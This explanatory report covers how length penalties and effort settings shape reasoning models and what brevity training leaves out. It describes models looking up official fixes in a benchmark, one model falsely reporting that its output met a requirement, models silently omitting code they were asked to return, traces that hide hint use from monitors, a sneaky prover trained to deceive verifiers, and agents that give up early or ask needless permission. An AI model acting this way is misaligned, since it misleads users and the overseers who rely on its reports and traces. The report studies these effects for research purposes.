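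Speciale used many extra tokens for each correct answer it added. On AIME, V3.2 used about 17,000 tokens per correct answer, and Speciale used about 14 times as many for each additional one. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ratio was only three because V3.2 already used about 84,000 tokens per correct answer. By the earlier break-even formula, a penalty on all answers of more than 0.0084 per thousand tokens would favour V3.2's shorter answers on all six tests. The worked examples used a penalty six times that threshold.

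Other differences in training probably explain part of the gap, which these calculations attribute entirely to length. DeepSeek trained Speciale only on reasoning data, but trained V3.2 on agent tasks and human preferences as well. Speciale's training also included a dataset and a reward for mathematical proofs. The proof training can't easily explain the gains on LiveCodeBench and GPQA, but the narrower mix of data might. DeepSeek says, however, that a length constraint limited V3.2's scores and that removing it improved them.

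High accuracy does not always take as many tokens as Speciale used. In the same comparison, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.7% on Humanity's Last Exam with 15,000 tokens, fewer than either DeepSeek version used. On IMOAnswerBench, it came within 1.2 points of Speciale with 18,000 tokens instead of 45,000. A length penalty that reduces one model's accuracy may therefore have little or no effect on the accuracy of a stronger model.

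V3.2 also wrote too much when it used tools, despite the stricter limits. DeepSeek found that the model often checked its work repeatedly, which pushed some tasks past the 128,000-token limit and lowered its scores. Its reinforcement learning had not included those tool environments, so the brevity it learned in training may not have carried over.

### From a length penalty to alternating phases at Moonshot

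Moonshot AI has published more detail about its rewards. For Kimi k1.5, released in early 2025, it used the group-relative length reward described earlier. Liu and colleagues note that this reward encourages shorter answers, whether they are correct or wrong.

Moonshot first trained k1.5 without the length reward because early experiments suggested that the reward slowed learning. It added the reward later and kept it until training ended.

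In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot reports that models trained under rigid token budgets often can't use extra tokens later, and cut their reasoning short even when a hard problem needs more. Moonshot calls this "length-overfitting". Zavidnyi and colleagues found the same problem when they trained a small model under a 4,000-token cap and then allowed it 64,000.

Moonshot's remedy, called Toggle, switches between two rewards every fixed number of training steps. In the budget phase, the reward is:

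R = c if L ≤ budget, or if the problem's pass rate is below a threshold; otherwise 0

In the other phase, the reward is just c, and the model may write up to the maximum length. The budget for each problem is a chosen percentile of the lengths of the correct answers to that problem. Moonshot measures the budget once, at the start of training, and keeps it fixed.

In the budget phase, Toggle is a cut-off that spares hard problems. Take the four rollouts from earlier, in which A and B are correct after 2,000 and 6,000 tokens and C and D are wrong. If the budget is the median length of the correct answers, it is 4,000 tokens. With a threshold of 40%, the budget applies because the pass rate is 50%. Moonshot's algorithm subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation, which gives these advantages:

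| Rollout | Budget phase | Unrestricted phase | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, 2,000 tokens | +0.75 | +0.50 | +0.625 |
| B: correct, 6,000 tokens | −0.25 | +0.50 | +0.125 |
| C and D: wrong | −0.25 | −0.50 | −0.375 |

A permanent cut-off would keep pushing the model away from B's solution. Over a full cycle of Toggle, training still slightly favours B, though much less than it favours A. On a problem with a pass rate below 40%, both phases would treat A and B equally.

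The fixed budget has drawbacks. If the model could at the start solve a problem only by an unusually short route, the budget may later exclude longer solutions that work more reliably. The formula also gives no budget for a problem the model never solved at the start.

Moonshot tested Toggle on an earlier model, K2 Thinking. Average output fell by 25% to 30%, with a negligible effect on performance, according to the company. Repeated checks and mechanical calculations became much less common. Training only on mathematics and programming also shortened the model's output on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, with a marginal loss of accuracy. K2 Thinking has about a trillion parameters, many more than the models in most controlled experiments. But the results don't show whether the alternation protected accuracy. A comparison with a model trained under a permanent budget could test that, especially if both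 models were then given more tokens to use.

K2.5 scored 96.1% on AIME 2025 using 25,000 tokens, compared with 94.5% and 30,000 tokens for K2 Thinking. On IMOAnswerBench, it scored 81.8% using 36,000 tokens, compared with 78.6% and 37,000. This pattern is consistent with Toggle's threshold, which should reduce token use less on harder problems. But K2.5 also had much more training, so its higher accuracy and lower token use may have other causes.

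For tasks that K2.5 divides among several copies of itself, Moonshot limits time instead of total work. It counts "critical steps", which are the main agent's steps plus those of the slowest copy in each parallel stage. If the main agent takes one step and three copies then take 10, 12 and 20, the total is 43 steps but only 21 are critical. The limit therefore doesn't discourage exploring several approaches in parallel. In broad web searches, this arrangement was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent and raised accuracy from 72.8% to 79.0%. It may use more tokens overall, so it suits users who care more about waiting time than cost.

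### Several reasoning lengths in one model

DeepSeek's next generation replaced separate versions with modes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a small model, Flash, and a large one, Pro. Both have a non-reasoning mode and two reasoning modes, High and Max. DeepSeek first trained specialist models for the modes, with different length penalties and token limits, then distilled them into one model. That model wrote its own attempts, and training moved its token choices towards the relevant specialist's. This replaced the final reinforcement learning stage that DeepSeek had used for V3.2, so the released model learned how long to reason from the specialists instead of from a length penalty of its own.

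The table gives accuracy in the three modes. Terminal-Bench tests an agent on command-line tasks. Apex is a set of especially hard mathematics problems, and Apex Shortlist is a related, easier set.

| Test | V4-Flash: none, High, Max | V4-Pro: none, High, Max |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83.0%, 86.4%, 86.2% | 82.9%, 87.1%, 87.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.2%, 87.4%, 88.1% | 72.9%, 89.1%, 90.1% |
| HMMT, February 2026 | 40.8%, 91.9%, 94.8% | 31.7%, 94.0%, 95.2% |
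| LiveCodeBench | 55.2%, 88.4%, 91.6% | 56.8%, 89.8%, 93.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 49.1%, 56.6%, 56.9% | 59.1%, 63.3%, 67.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.1%, 29.4%, 34.8% | 7.7%, 34.5%, 37.7% |
| Apex Shortlist | 9.3%, 72.1%, 85.7% | 9.2%, 85.5%, 90.2% |
| Apex | 1.0%, 19.1%, 33.0% | 0.4%, 27.4%, 38.3% |

Moving from no reasoning to High raised accuracy greatly in mathematics but only modestly on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge as much as reasoning. Moving from High to Max made little difference on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, but on Apex it added 13.9 points for Flash and 10.9 for Pro. DeepSeek concludes that Max helps most on the hardest tasks.

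That conclusion depends partly on how the gain is measured. A model that already scores 94% can gain only six more points. Max removed 36% of Pro's remaining errors on LiveCodeBench and 32% on Apex Shortlist, but only 15% on Apex and 5% on Humanity's Last Exam. Measured by the share of errors removed, extra reasoning helped most on problems that were difficult but mostly within the model's reach. He and colleagues found a similar pattern in small models, where length mattered most on partly solvable problems.

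The change from High to Max also involves more than the length penalty. DeepSeek tested High with a limit of 128,000 tokens and Max with 384,000. In Max mode, it added an instruction to test the logic thoroughly and write out every intermediate step. For mathematics, it also asked Pro in Max mode to support each answer with a rigorous proof. The table therefore shows what a user gains by choosing Max, but not how much a stronger length penalty would reduce accuracy.

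DeepSeek also found that a training system can favour brevity by accident. Its system often interrupts a rollout because a machine fails or is needed for more urgent work. If interrupted rollouts restarted from the beginning, short ones would be more likely to finish. With a 1% chance of interruption per thousand tokens, for example, a 2,000-token rollout would finish without interruption 98% of the time, and a 50,000-token rollout only 61% of the time. The model would then learn from too many short rollouts, even with no length penalty. DeepSeek avoids this by saving each token as the model writes it and resuming from the last one saved.

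Later models offer finer control. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes controllable reasoning effort in reinforcement learning, with an exponential token penalty. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose input includes an effort value that sets a token budget. A rollout that uses up the budget ends and earns no reward for correctness. A linear length penalty favours the shorter of two solutions with equal correctness rewards. If the penalty also applies to wrong solutions, which earn nothing for correctness, Beam's reward favours shorter wrong solutions over longer ones.

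Varying the budget might prevent the problem Moonshot found with rigid budgets, because the model is trained at many lengths. Beam's results are consistent with this. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, the final model kept improving up to an effort value of 512, where it solved 41% of tasks on the first attempt. Reinforcement learning had widened the range over which extra effort helped. The published curves can't show whether Beam would have done better without the penalty, because they compare stages of one training run.

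Developers disclose different amounts about these choices. ServiceNow published both the formula and the weight of the penalty for Apriel-Reasoner. Moonshot gives Toggle's formula but not its threshold, its percentile or the length of its phases. DeepSeek says that V4's modes had different penalties but not how strong they were. Without these details, outsiders can't use the break-even formula to check when the rewards for Toggle and V4 would favour a guess.

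### Choosing a default: Claude Code

Users can change an effort setting, but the developer still has to choose the default. When Kimi launched K3, the successor to the K2 models, it made maximum effort the default and promised low and high modes later. Anthropic tried a lower default in Claude Code, its tool for editing and running code with Claude models, and explained what happened in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026.

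Anthropic released its Opus 4.6 model in Claude Code in February with high effort as the default. Some users complained that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks, and let users do more before reaching their usage limits. On March 4, the company made medium the default and explained the change in a message inside the product.

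Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting easier to see and change, but most users stayed on medium. On April 7, it reversed the decision after users said they would rather start with higher effort and lower it for simple tasks. High became the default for most models, and Opus 4.7 launched with a still higher default, "xhigh".

Anthropic's tests and its users may both have been right. Medium effort can work almost as well as higher effort on most tasks but fail on a few difficult ones, and users probably remember those failures more than the time they saved on the rest. This explanation is a guess, because the company did not publish its test results by difficulty. But the episode shows that a poor default still affects most users when few of them change the effort setting.

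The second change was meant to shorten the text that users see. Opus 4.7 tends to be verbose, which Anthropic says makes it better at hard problems but uses more tokens. The company used model training, product changes and new instructions in the system prompt, which the model reads before each conversation. One instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task needed more detail.

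Anthropic tested this instruction for several weeks, found no loss on the evaluations it ran, and released it on April 16. It then investigated the complaints by removing lines from the prompt one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed that the instruction lowered performance by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so Anthropic removed it on April 20.

A 3% drop on one evaluation out of several is modest evidence, especially because Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or give a margin of error. Seeing the same drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation. The instruction limited visible text but not the reasoning trace, so the result suggests that the notes a model writes between actions can help it work. It also shows that a narrow set of tests can easily miss a drop caused by brevity. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on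 each model whenever it changes the system prompt, and to release changes that might affect intelligence more gradually.

### The dispute over Claude Code's decline

In one prominent complaint, Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chip maker AMD, said that Claude Code had got worse since about February 2026. TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'* reports that she based this conclusion on an analysis of more than 6,800 coding sessions, which included nearly 235,000 tool calls and nearly 18,000 blocks of reasoning. She said Claude Code had begun to edit code before studying it and was following the project's conventions less closely.

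Laurenzo ran an automatic check for cases where Claude gave up early, avoided responsibility or asked for permission it didn't need. The check found none in early March and about ten a day afterwards. She connected Claude's decline to an update that hid its reasoning from users, and argued that long reasoning is essential for advanced engineering.

Anthropic disputed the cause, saying the update hid the reasoning on screen but didn't reduce it. It pointed instead to two other changes, a medium default for effort and a feature introduced with Opus 4.6 that lets the model set how long it reasons. Users who wanted more reasoning could set effort to high, and the company said it would test a higher default for business customers.

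The increase in early stopping fits the March 4 change of default, since one would expect too little effort to make the model give up early. But Laurenzo's analysis compares one group's sessions before and after several overlapping changes, including an unrelated bug that, from March 26, made Claude forget its earlier reasoning. The group's tasks may also have changed. A decline that began in February would need another explanation as well, because the earliest change Anthropic has admitted to was in March. Her data are therefore good evidence that the tool's behavior changed, but weak evidence that shorter reasoning caused the change.

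### What higher effort buys

In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models on the same tasks at every effort level. The models included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The tasks came from AIME 2026, GPQA and two tests for agents: SWE-Bench Pro, in which a model fixes problems in real software projects, and Terminal-Bench.

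More effort often solved more tasks overall, but not at every step. GPT-5.6 Sol, the main version, solved 76 of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks at high effort and 73 at xhigh, gaining five tasks and losing eight. Each task was run only once, and chance alone would split 13 changes at least that unevenly 58% of the time, so this is no evidence that xhigh is worse. When Sun and colleagues ran a different set of software tasks four times each, the number of reversals was also about what chance would produce. The Terminal-Bench result does suggest that Sol had little to gain from xhigh on this test, just as accuracy in some training experiments peaked at an intermediate length.

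Higher effort was much more expensive even on tasks that the model could solve at low effort. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Sol solved at every setting, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh. Much of the increase came from the number of steps, which rose from 14.7 to 28.4. An agent typically rereads the whole history of its work at each step, so extra steps add to the cost even if each one involves little new reasoning. Across all the models and tests, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest on tasks that every setting solved.

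Turning reasoning off could also raise the cost. On tasks that another version, GPT-5.6 Luna, solved at every setting, it took 21.5 steps without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and running it without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much. The model apparently had to work by trial and error because it had no plan. A length penalty that counts only reasoning tokens could therefore make an agent more expensive to run.

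Some of the accuracy gained at higher effort may come from looking up the answer. In SWE-Bench Pro, a project's history can contain the official fix, which Sol read on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol's success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Scores from the original test can therefore exaggerate how much problem-solving improves with longer reasoning.

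Models also checked their work more at higher effort, often without changing the outcome. Claude Sonnet 5's average number of checks rose from 6.6 at its lowest reasoning level to 12.3 at its highest on Terminal-Bench tasks that it passed at both levels, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks that it failed at both. On a DNA sequence design task, Sol passed at low effort. At its highest effort, it reported that its output met a numerical requirement, but the output failed the test's check of that requirement.

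Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest effort and moving to the highest only if an outside check finds the answer wrong. This matched or beat the accuracy of the highest setting on every test and cost less for most of the commercial models. The accuracy result is partly due to the method getting a second attempt when the first fails, while the highest setting alone gets only one. The saving is more informative, but it depends on a reliable check, such as a set of software tests. Without one, the user has to choose the effort level in advance, and the models couldn't reliably choose it themselves from a description of the task.

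## What does a model leave out when it is rewarded for brevity, and does its reasoning show it?

A model rewarded for brevity tends to leave out second thoughts, careful checking and text that it only has to copy. Its reasoning trace only sometimes shows what it skipped. Researchers disagree about whether brevity also makes a model less open about what influenced its answer, largely because they define openness differently. All the evidence on these side effects comes from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and much of it comes from a single two-week project.

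### A search for side effects

In early 2026, two researchers spent about two weeks looking for changes that a length penalty causes besides shorter answers. They trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B on mathematics problems with Arora and Zanette's penalty, which applies only to correct answers. Like Arora and Zanette, they left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. For Qwen3-4B, they used 2,400 problems from Arora and Zanette's collection. The strongest training cut that model's output to about 15% of its original length, with no sign of length collapse.

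Accuracy on AIME 2025 seemed to hold, but the test used only one attempt at each of the 30 problems, so the margin of error is about 17 points. It would have revealed a collapse in accuracy, but could easily have missed a loss like the 6 to 17 points that Rakotonirina and colleagues measured on the same exam with Qwen3-8B.

The two researchers then examined two tasks where a model might skip work. In one, they gave Qwen3-4B a text of about 2,500 tokens with a single misspelling, "independant", and asked how many spelling errors it contained. The original model went through the text word by word and was right in 94% of 100 attempts. After 100 training steps with α = 0.4, the model was right in 84%. In half of the wrong attempts, it had checked the text a paragraph at a time and concluded that there were no errors.

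Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about one time in 40. But all the attempts used the same text and the same misspelling, so the result may not carry over to other texts. The comparison is also with the untrained model, not with one trained for correctness alone, so the penalty may not have caused the whole drop.

The model's plan to go paragraph by paragraph appears at the start of its trace, so it had learned to pick a plan that took less work, not just to trim its sentences. It could still do the job properly, because it went back to checking every word when prompted to think step by step.

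### Code that the model didn't copy

The second task came from a test of refactoring, or reorganising code without changing what it does. The model received the code for a class, a bundle of related functions called methods. It had to turn one method into a standalone function, update any method that used it, and return the complete code. The two researchers compared three models: the original Qwen3-4B, a version trained for 100 steps without a length penalty, and their most compressed version, trained for 100 steps at α = 0.4 and another 60 at α = 0.6. Each model made 50 attempts per task.

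On two of the tasks, the compressed model's success rate dropped sharply. It wrote the new function correctly and then began copying out the class, but often stopped where the extracted method had been, leaving out the methods that followed. None of these methods used the extracted one, so the model only needed to copy them unchanged.

The researchers tested whether the model would also skip real work by reordering the methods so that a later one needed an edit. Performance recovered completely. They conclude that the model still completes the task "in essence" and drops only what is not substantial. That reading is generous, because the user asked for complete, working code, and anyone who replaced the original file with the model's version would lose the missing methods. But the experiment shows that the model distinguished between copying and editing.

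In this case, another language model read the reasoning traces and could not tell which answers would leave methods out. The model that wrote them may not have been hiding anything. Training also reinforces the token that ends a short successful answer, so a model can learn to stop early without stating that decision in its reasoning. A monitor that looks for suspicious reasoning would then find none.

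The researchers picked these two tasks because scores had fallen on them, so the tasks don't show how common such omissions are. The compressed model also had 60 more training steps than the version trained without a penalty.

### Fewer second thoughts

A model backtracks when it abandons a line of work and returns to an earlier point, usually with a word such as "Wait". Arora and Zanette found that their training cut the average number of backtracks in a MATH-500 answer by two thirds, from 19.14 to 6.39. At first glance, the trained model seems much less likely to reconsider its work.

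Counts of behaviors such as backtracking have to be divided by length to be useful, because a shorter trace has fewer of everything. With α at 0.4, MATH-500 answers became 68% shorter for the 1.5B model and 57% shorter for the 7B model. If backtracks fell by two-thirds in both models, the number per thousand tokens would stay about the same in the 1.5B model and fall by about a fifth in the 7B model.

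The side-effects study measured backtracking by counting how often "wait" appeared per token. On the mathematics training problems, the rate fell as training with the length penalty went on. This happened because, among correct answers to the same problem, the longest usually backtracked more often per token than the shortest, so rewarding short answers also rewarded less frequent backtracking.

On multiple-choice questions with a planted hint, however, the model's overall backtracking rate in answers that followed the hint was about the same with α at 0.4 as with no penalty. Among short answers, the penalised model backtracked more. The researchers say the results resemble Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are pooled. But the rate fell in mathematics and rose in short multiple-choice answers, so the difference may simply reflect the tasks.

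Some backtracking is overthinking, so a model that backtracks less doesn't necessarily reason worse. Backtracking less does harm when a second look would have caught a mistake, but we can't tell the two cases apart from the rate of backtracking alone.

### Testing whether a trace admits a hint

If a model is short of words, it might leave out the real reason for its answer. Researchers test this property, called faithfulness, by planting a reason and checking whether the trace acknowledges it:

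1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It answers the same question again, but now the prompt contains a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B.
3. If the model switches from another option to B, the researchers take the hint to be the cause.
4. They check whether the trace acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose traces do.

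Arora and Zanette searched their models' traces for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". They found fewer acknowledgements after training with the length penalty and concluded that the penalty reduces faithfulness.

The side-effects study reached the opposite conclusion. The researchers ran the test on 5,000 questions with several kinds of hint, and instead of searching for words, they had a language model judge whether each trace used the hint as a reason for the answer. Mentioning the professor and then stating the need to reason independently did not count. By this measure, faithfulness rose with the penalty coefficient and with the number of training steps in both models they had trained. It also rose in Arora and Zanette's trained models.

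Both findings can be true of the same traces. Suppose that each of two models switches to the hinted option on 100 questions, and that their traces divide up as follows (the numbers are invented):

| What the trace does with the hint | Original model | Model trained for brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Gives it as a reason for the answer | 30 | 45 |
| Mentions it but claims to reason independently | 40 | 10 |
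| Doesn't mention it | 30 | 45 |
| **Rate by word search** | **70%** | **55%** |
| **Rate by stated reliance** | **30%** | **45%** |

Which measure is better depends on what the reader needs from the trace. Someone monitoring a model for outside influence mainly wants to know that the hint was there, so a bare mention is enough. By that standard the brief model is worse, because 45 of its traces omit the hint, compared with 30. Someone who wants the trace to give the true cause of the answer will prefer the brief model. The 40 traces that mention the hint but then rule it out as a cause even mislead the reader, since the answer did change when the hint appeared.

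The results of a word search also depend on the exact list of phrases. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) searches for phrases such as "You said", "You're right", "I agree" and "Hint". That list would catch a trace containing "You said B, but I should check" but miss one containing "the professor is probably right". Each list has to fit the wording of the hints, so results based on different lists aren't directly comparable.

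### The judge and the position of the hint

To check whether the definition caused the disagreement, the two researchers tried to reproduce Arora and Zanette's result. When they searched the traces for mentions of the hint, as Arora and Zanette had, their rates fell within the 95% confidence interval for all but one of the trained models. These rates were quite different from the language model judge's counts, but the researchers attribute only a small part of that gap to replacing the judge with a word search.

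Most of the gap came from the hint's position in the prompt, and the reproduction worked only once the researchers had found the right position. The rates differed considerably depending on whether the hint came at the start, in the middle or at the end. For their main results, the researchers put it in the middle, partly because that made the model switch answers most often. This is sensible for collecting data, but it means that a faithfulness rate describes a model together with a particular prompt, so a rate of 40% under one layout can't be compared with 60% under another.

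A judge may also find reliance easier to see in a short trace. The deciding reason is usually plain in a trace of four sentences, but hard to identify in one where the model reverses its conclusion six times over 3,000 tokens. Some of the measured rise could therefore come from clearer writing rather than more disclosure. Human readers could test this by judging traces of matched length.

The denominator of the faithfulness rate can shift too. It includes only answers that switch to the hinted option, and some of those would have switched without the hint, because a model sampled twice doesn't always choose the same answer. A trace that doesn't mention the hint is faithful if the hint played no part. If brevity training changes how often a model's answer varies between samples, it will change the faithfulness rate.

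The researchers added a second test that avoids some of these problems. After a model had switched to the hinted option, they showed it its own trace and asked whether the hint had been a significant input. They then asked it to confirm that it had not relied on the hint, so that a tendency to answer yes would not distort the result. A model scored 1 if both answers acknowledged the hint's influence and 0.5 if only one did. When its trace had mentioned the hint, the penalised model was more likely than the original model to acknowledge using it. This was still true when both models read the same trace, written by the original model, so differences between their traces do not seem to fully explain the result.

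### Why would brevity make a model more open?

Nobody has a good explanation. Training used mathematics problems without hints, and the penalty applied only to correct answers, so the reward did not directly encourage or discourage admitting an influence.

The obvious explanation is that short traces were more faithful all along, and training just produced more of them. The researchers tested it by sorting the answers of Qwen3-4B into groups by length and calculating

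expected rate = sum over length groups of (share of the trained model's answers in the group) × (original model's faithfulness rate in the group)

Suppose the original model is faithful in 60% of short traces and 30% of long ones, and one in five of its traces is short. Its overall rate is 36%. If training raises the share of short traces to four in five and changes nothing else, the rate will be 54%. If the trained model instead reaches 66%, the change in length does not explain 12 of the 30 percentage points it gained, or 40% of the gain.

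In the real data, trace length left about 59% of the most heavily penalised model's gain in faithfulness unexplained. At the same length, its traces were more faithful than the original model's. Length may not have caused the other 41% either, because something else could have changed both length and faithfulness.

Two further attempts failed. The researchers first looked for a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponded to faithfulness, to see whether training had moved the model along it. Pushing the model in that direction made its traces more faithful, but pushing it the opposite way did not make them less faithful, so the researchers suspect the direction represented a tendency to mention the hint. They then looked at backtracking. Among traces of the same length, those with more backtracking were more often faithful, perhaps because the model has to mention the hint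 to resolve a conflict between its own answer and the hinted one. But brevity training generally reduces backtracking, which should have lowered faithfulness.

The improvement may also have a limit. So far, faithfulness has risen roughly linearly with compression, but in every version of Qwen3-4B it was highest for traces of moderate length and lower for the very shortest. A stronger penalty might shorten most traces past that peak, and in the extreme case an empty trace would contain no admissions.

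### Are shorter traces harder to monitor?

Developers and researchers check reasoning traces, often using a program to read them, to catch a model that cheats or follows instructions it shouldn't. A short trace is quicker to read, but they can't check whatever the model no longer writes down.

An example from Arora and Zanette shows how little of the reasoning trace can remain. Kathy has $300 and changes half into pounds at $1.64 and half into euros at $1.32. How many more euros than pounds will she have? With α at 0.2, the model worked out 91.46 pounds, 113.64 euros and a difference of 22.18 in its trace, then repeated the calculation in the answer. With α at 0.4, the trace contained no numbers, only a plan to calculate the amounts, convert each one and find the difference. The model did the calculation once, in the answer, and correctly got 22.

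The length penalty counts the whole output, so the model does the sum only in its answer instead of doing it in the reasoning trace as well. This only benefits the user, but a monitor that reads just the trace can no longer check the arithmetic or even tell what the answer will be.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) has a measure for this. It calls a trace sufficient if it largely determines the answer, and measures the uncertainty that remains:

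H(A | C)

Here A is the answer, C is the trace, and H is the entropy, which is zero when the trace leaves no doubt about the answer. The trace containing 22.18 would score close to zero, and the bare plan would score higher unless the reader redid the sum.

NeuronFeed's *Length penalties in AI reasoning models reduce transparency without stopping bias* summarises a recent experiment on versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B trained to reason at different lengths. The compressed traces mentioned misleading hints 7 to 35 percentage points less often than longer ones, but the hints influenced the final answers almost as often.

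For example, if a hint steers 40 out of 100 answers, and the share of those answers with traces that mention it falls from 60% to 40% as traces get shorter, the number steered without warning rises from 16 to 24. A monitor loses these warnings whatever the cause, but the drop doesn't show that the model avoids mentioning the hint in particular, because a shorter trace has less room to mention anything.

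Mentions of a hint can fall while stated reliance on it rises, as the invented table shows, so this need not contradict the side-effects study, which used one of the same models. A fall in mentions also agrees with what Arora and Zanette found. The evidence so far suggests that penalised models mention a hint less often, but more often acknowledge using it when they do. A direct test would apply both definitions to the same traces at several lengths, with the hint in a fixed position.

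Fewer mentions of a hint are harmless if the model has stopped relying on hints, so hint use must be measured as well as mentions. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* reports two rates in its arithmetic experiment, where the hint is a Stanford professor's guess that is right 75% of the time: the share of traces that contain the guessed number, and the share of wrong guesses that the model adopts as its answer. The first is a loose measure because the guess is usually correct, and a trace that works out the correct answer will then contain the number whether or not the model used the hint. The second is tighter because a model that does its own arithmetic will rarely arrive at the same wrong number.

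Hints like these could be more dangerous in training than in testing. A hint that is usually right works like the accurate guesses discussed earlier, which a correct-only penalty can favour over a full attempt. In the same worked example, α is 0.4, a full attempt takes 8,000 tokens and a quick answer takes 2,000. A quick answer copied from a hint that is right 75% of the time earns 0.69 on average, while a full attempt earns 0.68 even if it is always right. The penalty would therefore train the model to copy the hint, and any tokens used to admit the copying would lower the reward slightly further. The side-effects study used training problems without hints, so it could not have detected this.

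### Rewarding reasoning that others can check

A developer who wants readable reasoning can reward it directly. The best-known early attempt is a training game described by Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They use "legibility" for reasoning that is clear and easy to check. The game has three players, all language models:

1. A helpful prover writes correct solutions and tries to get the verifier to accept them.
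2. A sneaky prover writes incorrect solutions and tries to get the verifier to accept those.
3. The verifier, a smaller model, learns to predict which solutions are correct.

Training alternates between the verifier and the provers. The sneaky prover keeps coming up with errors that the verifier misses, the verifier learns to spot them, and the helpful prover then has to write solutions that the stricter verifier will accept. The verifier's small size matters because the verifier stands in for a person checking the work of a more capable system.

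During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues also asked people to check solutions under time pressure. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. The game that produces clearer proofs therefore also produces a model that is better at deceiving people, and a developer would have to keep that model out of use.

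The helpful prover becomes more accurate during training, but less so than it would if it were rewarded for correctness alone. This difference is called the legibility tax. To see how it can arise, suppose a model can solve a problem by a compact method that is right 90% of the time or a plainer one that is right 80% of the time. The verifier accepts half of the correct compact solutions and 90% of the correct plain ones. If a solution must be both correct and accepted to earn a reward of 1, the compact method earns 0.45 on average and the plain one 0.72. Training will favour the plain method, even though it is ten percentage points less accurate.

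*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the tax by giving the two jobs to different models. A solver, which stays fixed during training, finds the answer. A second model, the translator, learns to turn the solver's solution into a form that a verifier can check. In the example, the solver could keep using the compact method and be right 90% of the time, while the translator wrote out the missing steps.

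The paper reports stable training and better legibility without harm to accuracy, but it calls the legibility improvement qualitative and leaves a study with human readers to future work. It also acknowledges another possible cause of the tax, which is that the prover in the ordinary game had to write its proof without reasoning first. Letting it reason might have recovered some of the lost accuracy without a separate translator.

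A translation also solves only part of the monitoring problem. It can show that an answer is justified, which is enough for a proof or a calculation, but it can't recover what the solver never wrote down. If the solver used a professor's hint without saying so, a faithful translation of its solution would leave out the hint too.

Other researchers keep a single model and reward it for reasoning that several different models can follow. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* trains two "speaker" models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, with a panel of three "listeners" that includes a model from a third developer. A varied panel has an advantage over a single verifier because private shorthand that one listener can decode is less likely to work for all three.

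Shorter reasoning can be harder to check, so a developer who rewards both brevity and ease of checking has to decide how to balance saving tokens against saving the reader effort. The translator can reduce this conflict by letting the solver write tersely and expanding its work only when someone wants to check it. The translation also uses tokens, so the saving depends on how often people request one.

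### What an accuracy benchmark would miss

An accuracy benchmark scores final answers, so it can detect an omission only if the omission changes an answer on that test. AIME doesn't involve proofreading long texts or copying out files, so the model could show no loss of accuracy there and still skip words and methods in other tasks. A coding test would catch the missing methods if it ran the complete file, but not if it checked only the edited function.

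Such tests do not detect changes in how a model replies. The side-effects study gave its models 2,500 requests for help with fraud or deception and sorted the replies. After training with α at 0.4, flat refusals became more common by about 5 percentage points for Qwen3-4B, 8 for the 7B R1 distillation and 3 for the Nemotron model. Refusals with an explanation became rarer, and the share of requests that the models complied with barely changed. A flat refusal is shorter, so the models seem to have carried brevity over from mathematics to a task where it was not rewarded. On 100 ordinary chat requests, by contrast, a judge found no clear change in made-up facts, confusion, tone or the amount of information, though a sample that small would reveal only large differences.

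When a model relies on a hint without saying so, the effect is the hardest to detect from a score, because it can raise the score. If the hints are usually right, copying them makes the model's answers more accurate and shorter, and a developer who tracks only accuracy and length will mistake the change for progress. To detect this, the developer has to insert wrong hints, count how often the model copies them, and read the reasoning traces for the answers that changed.
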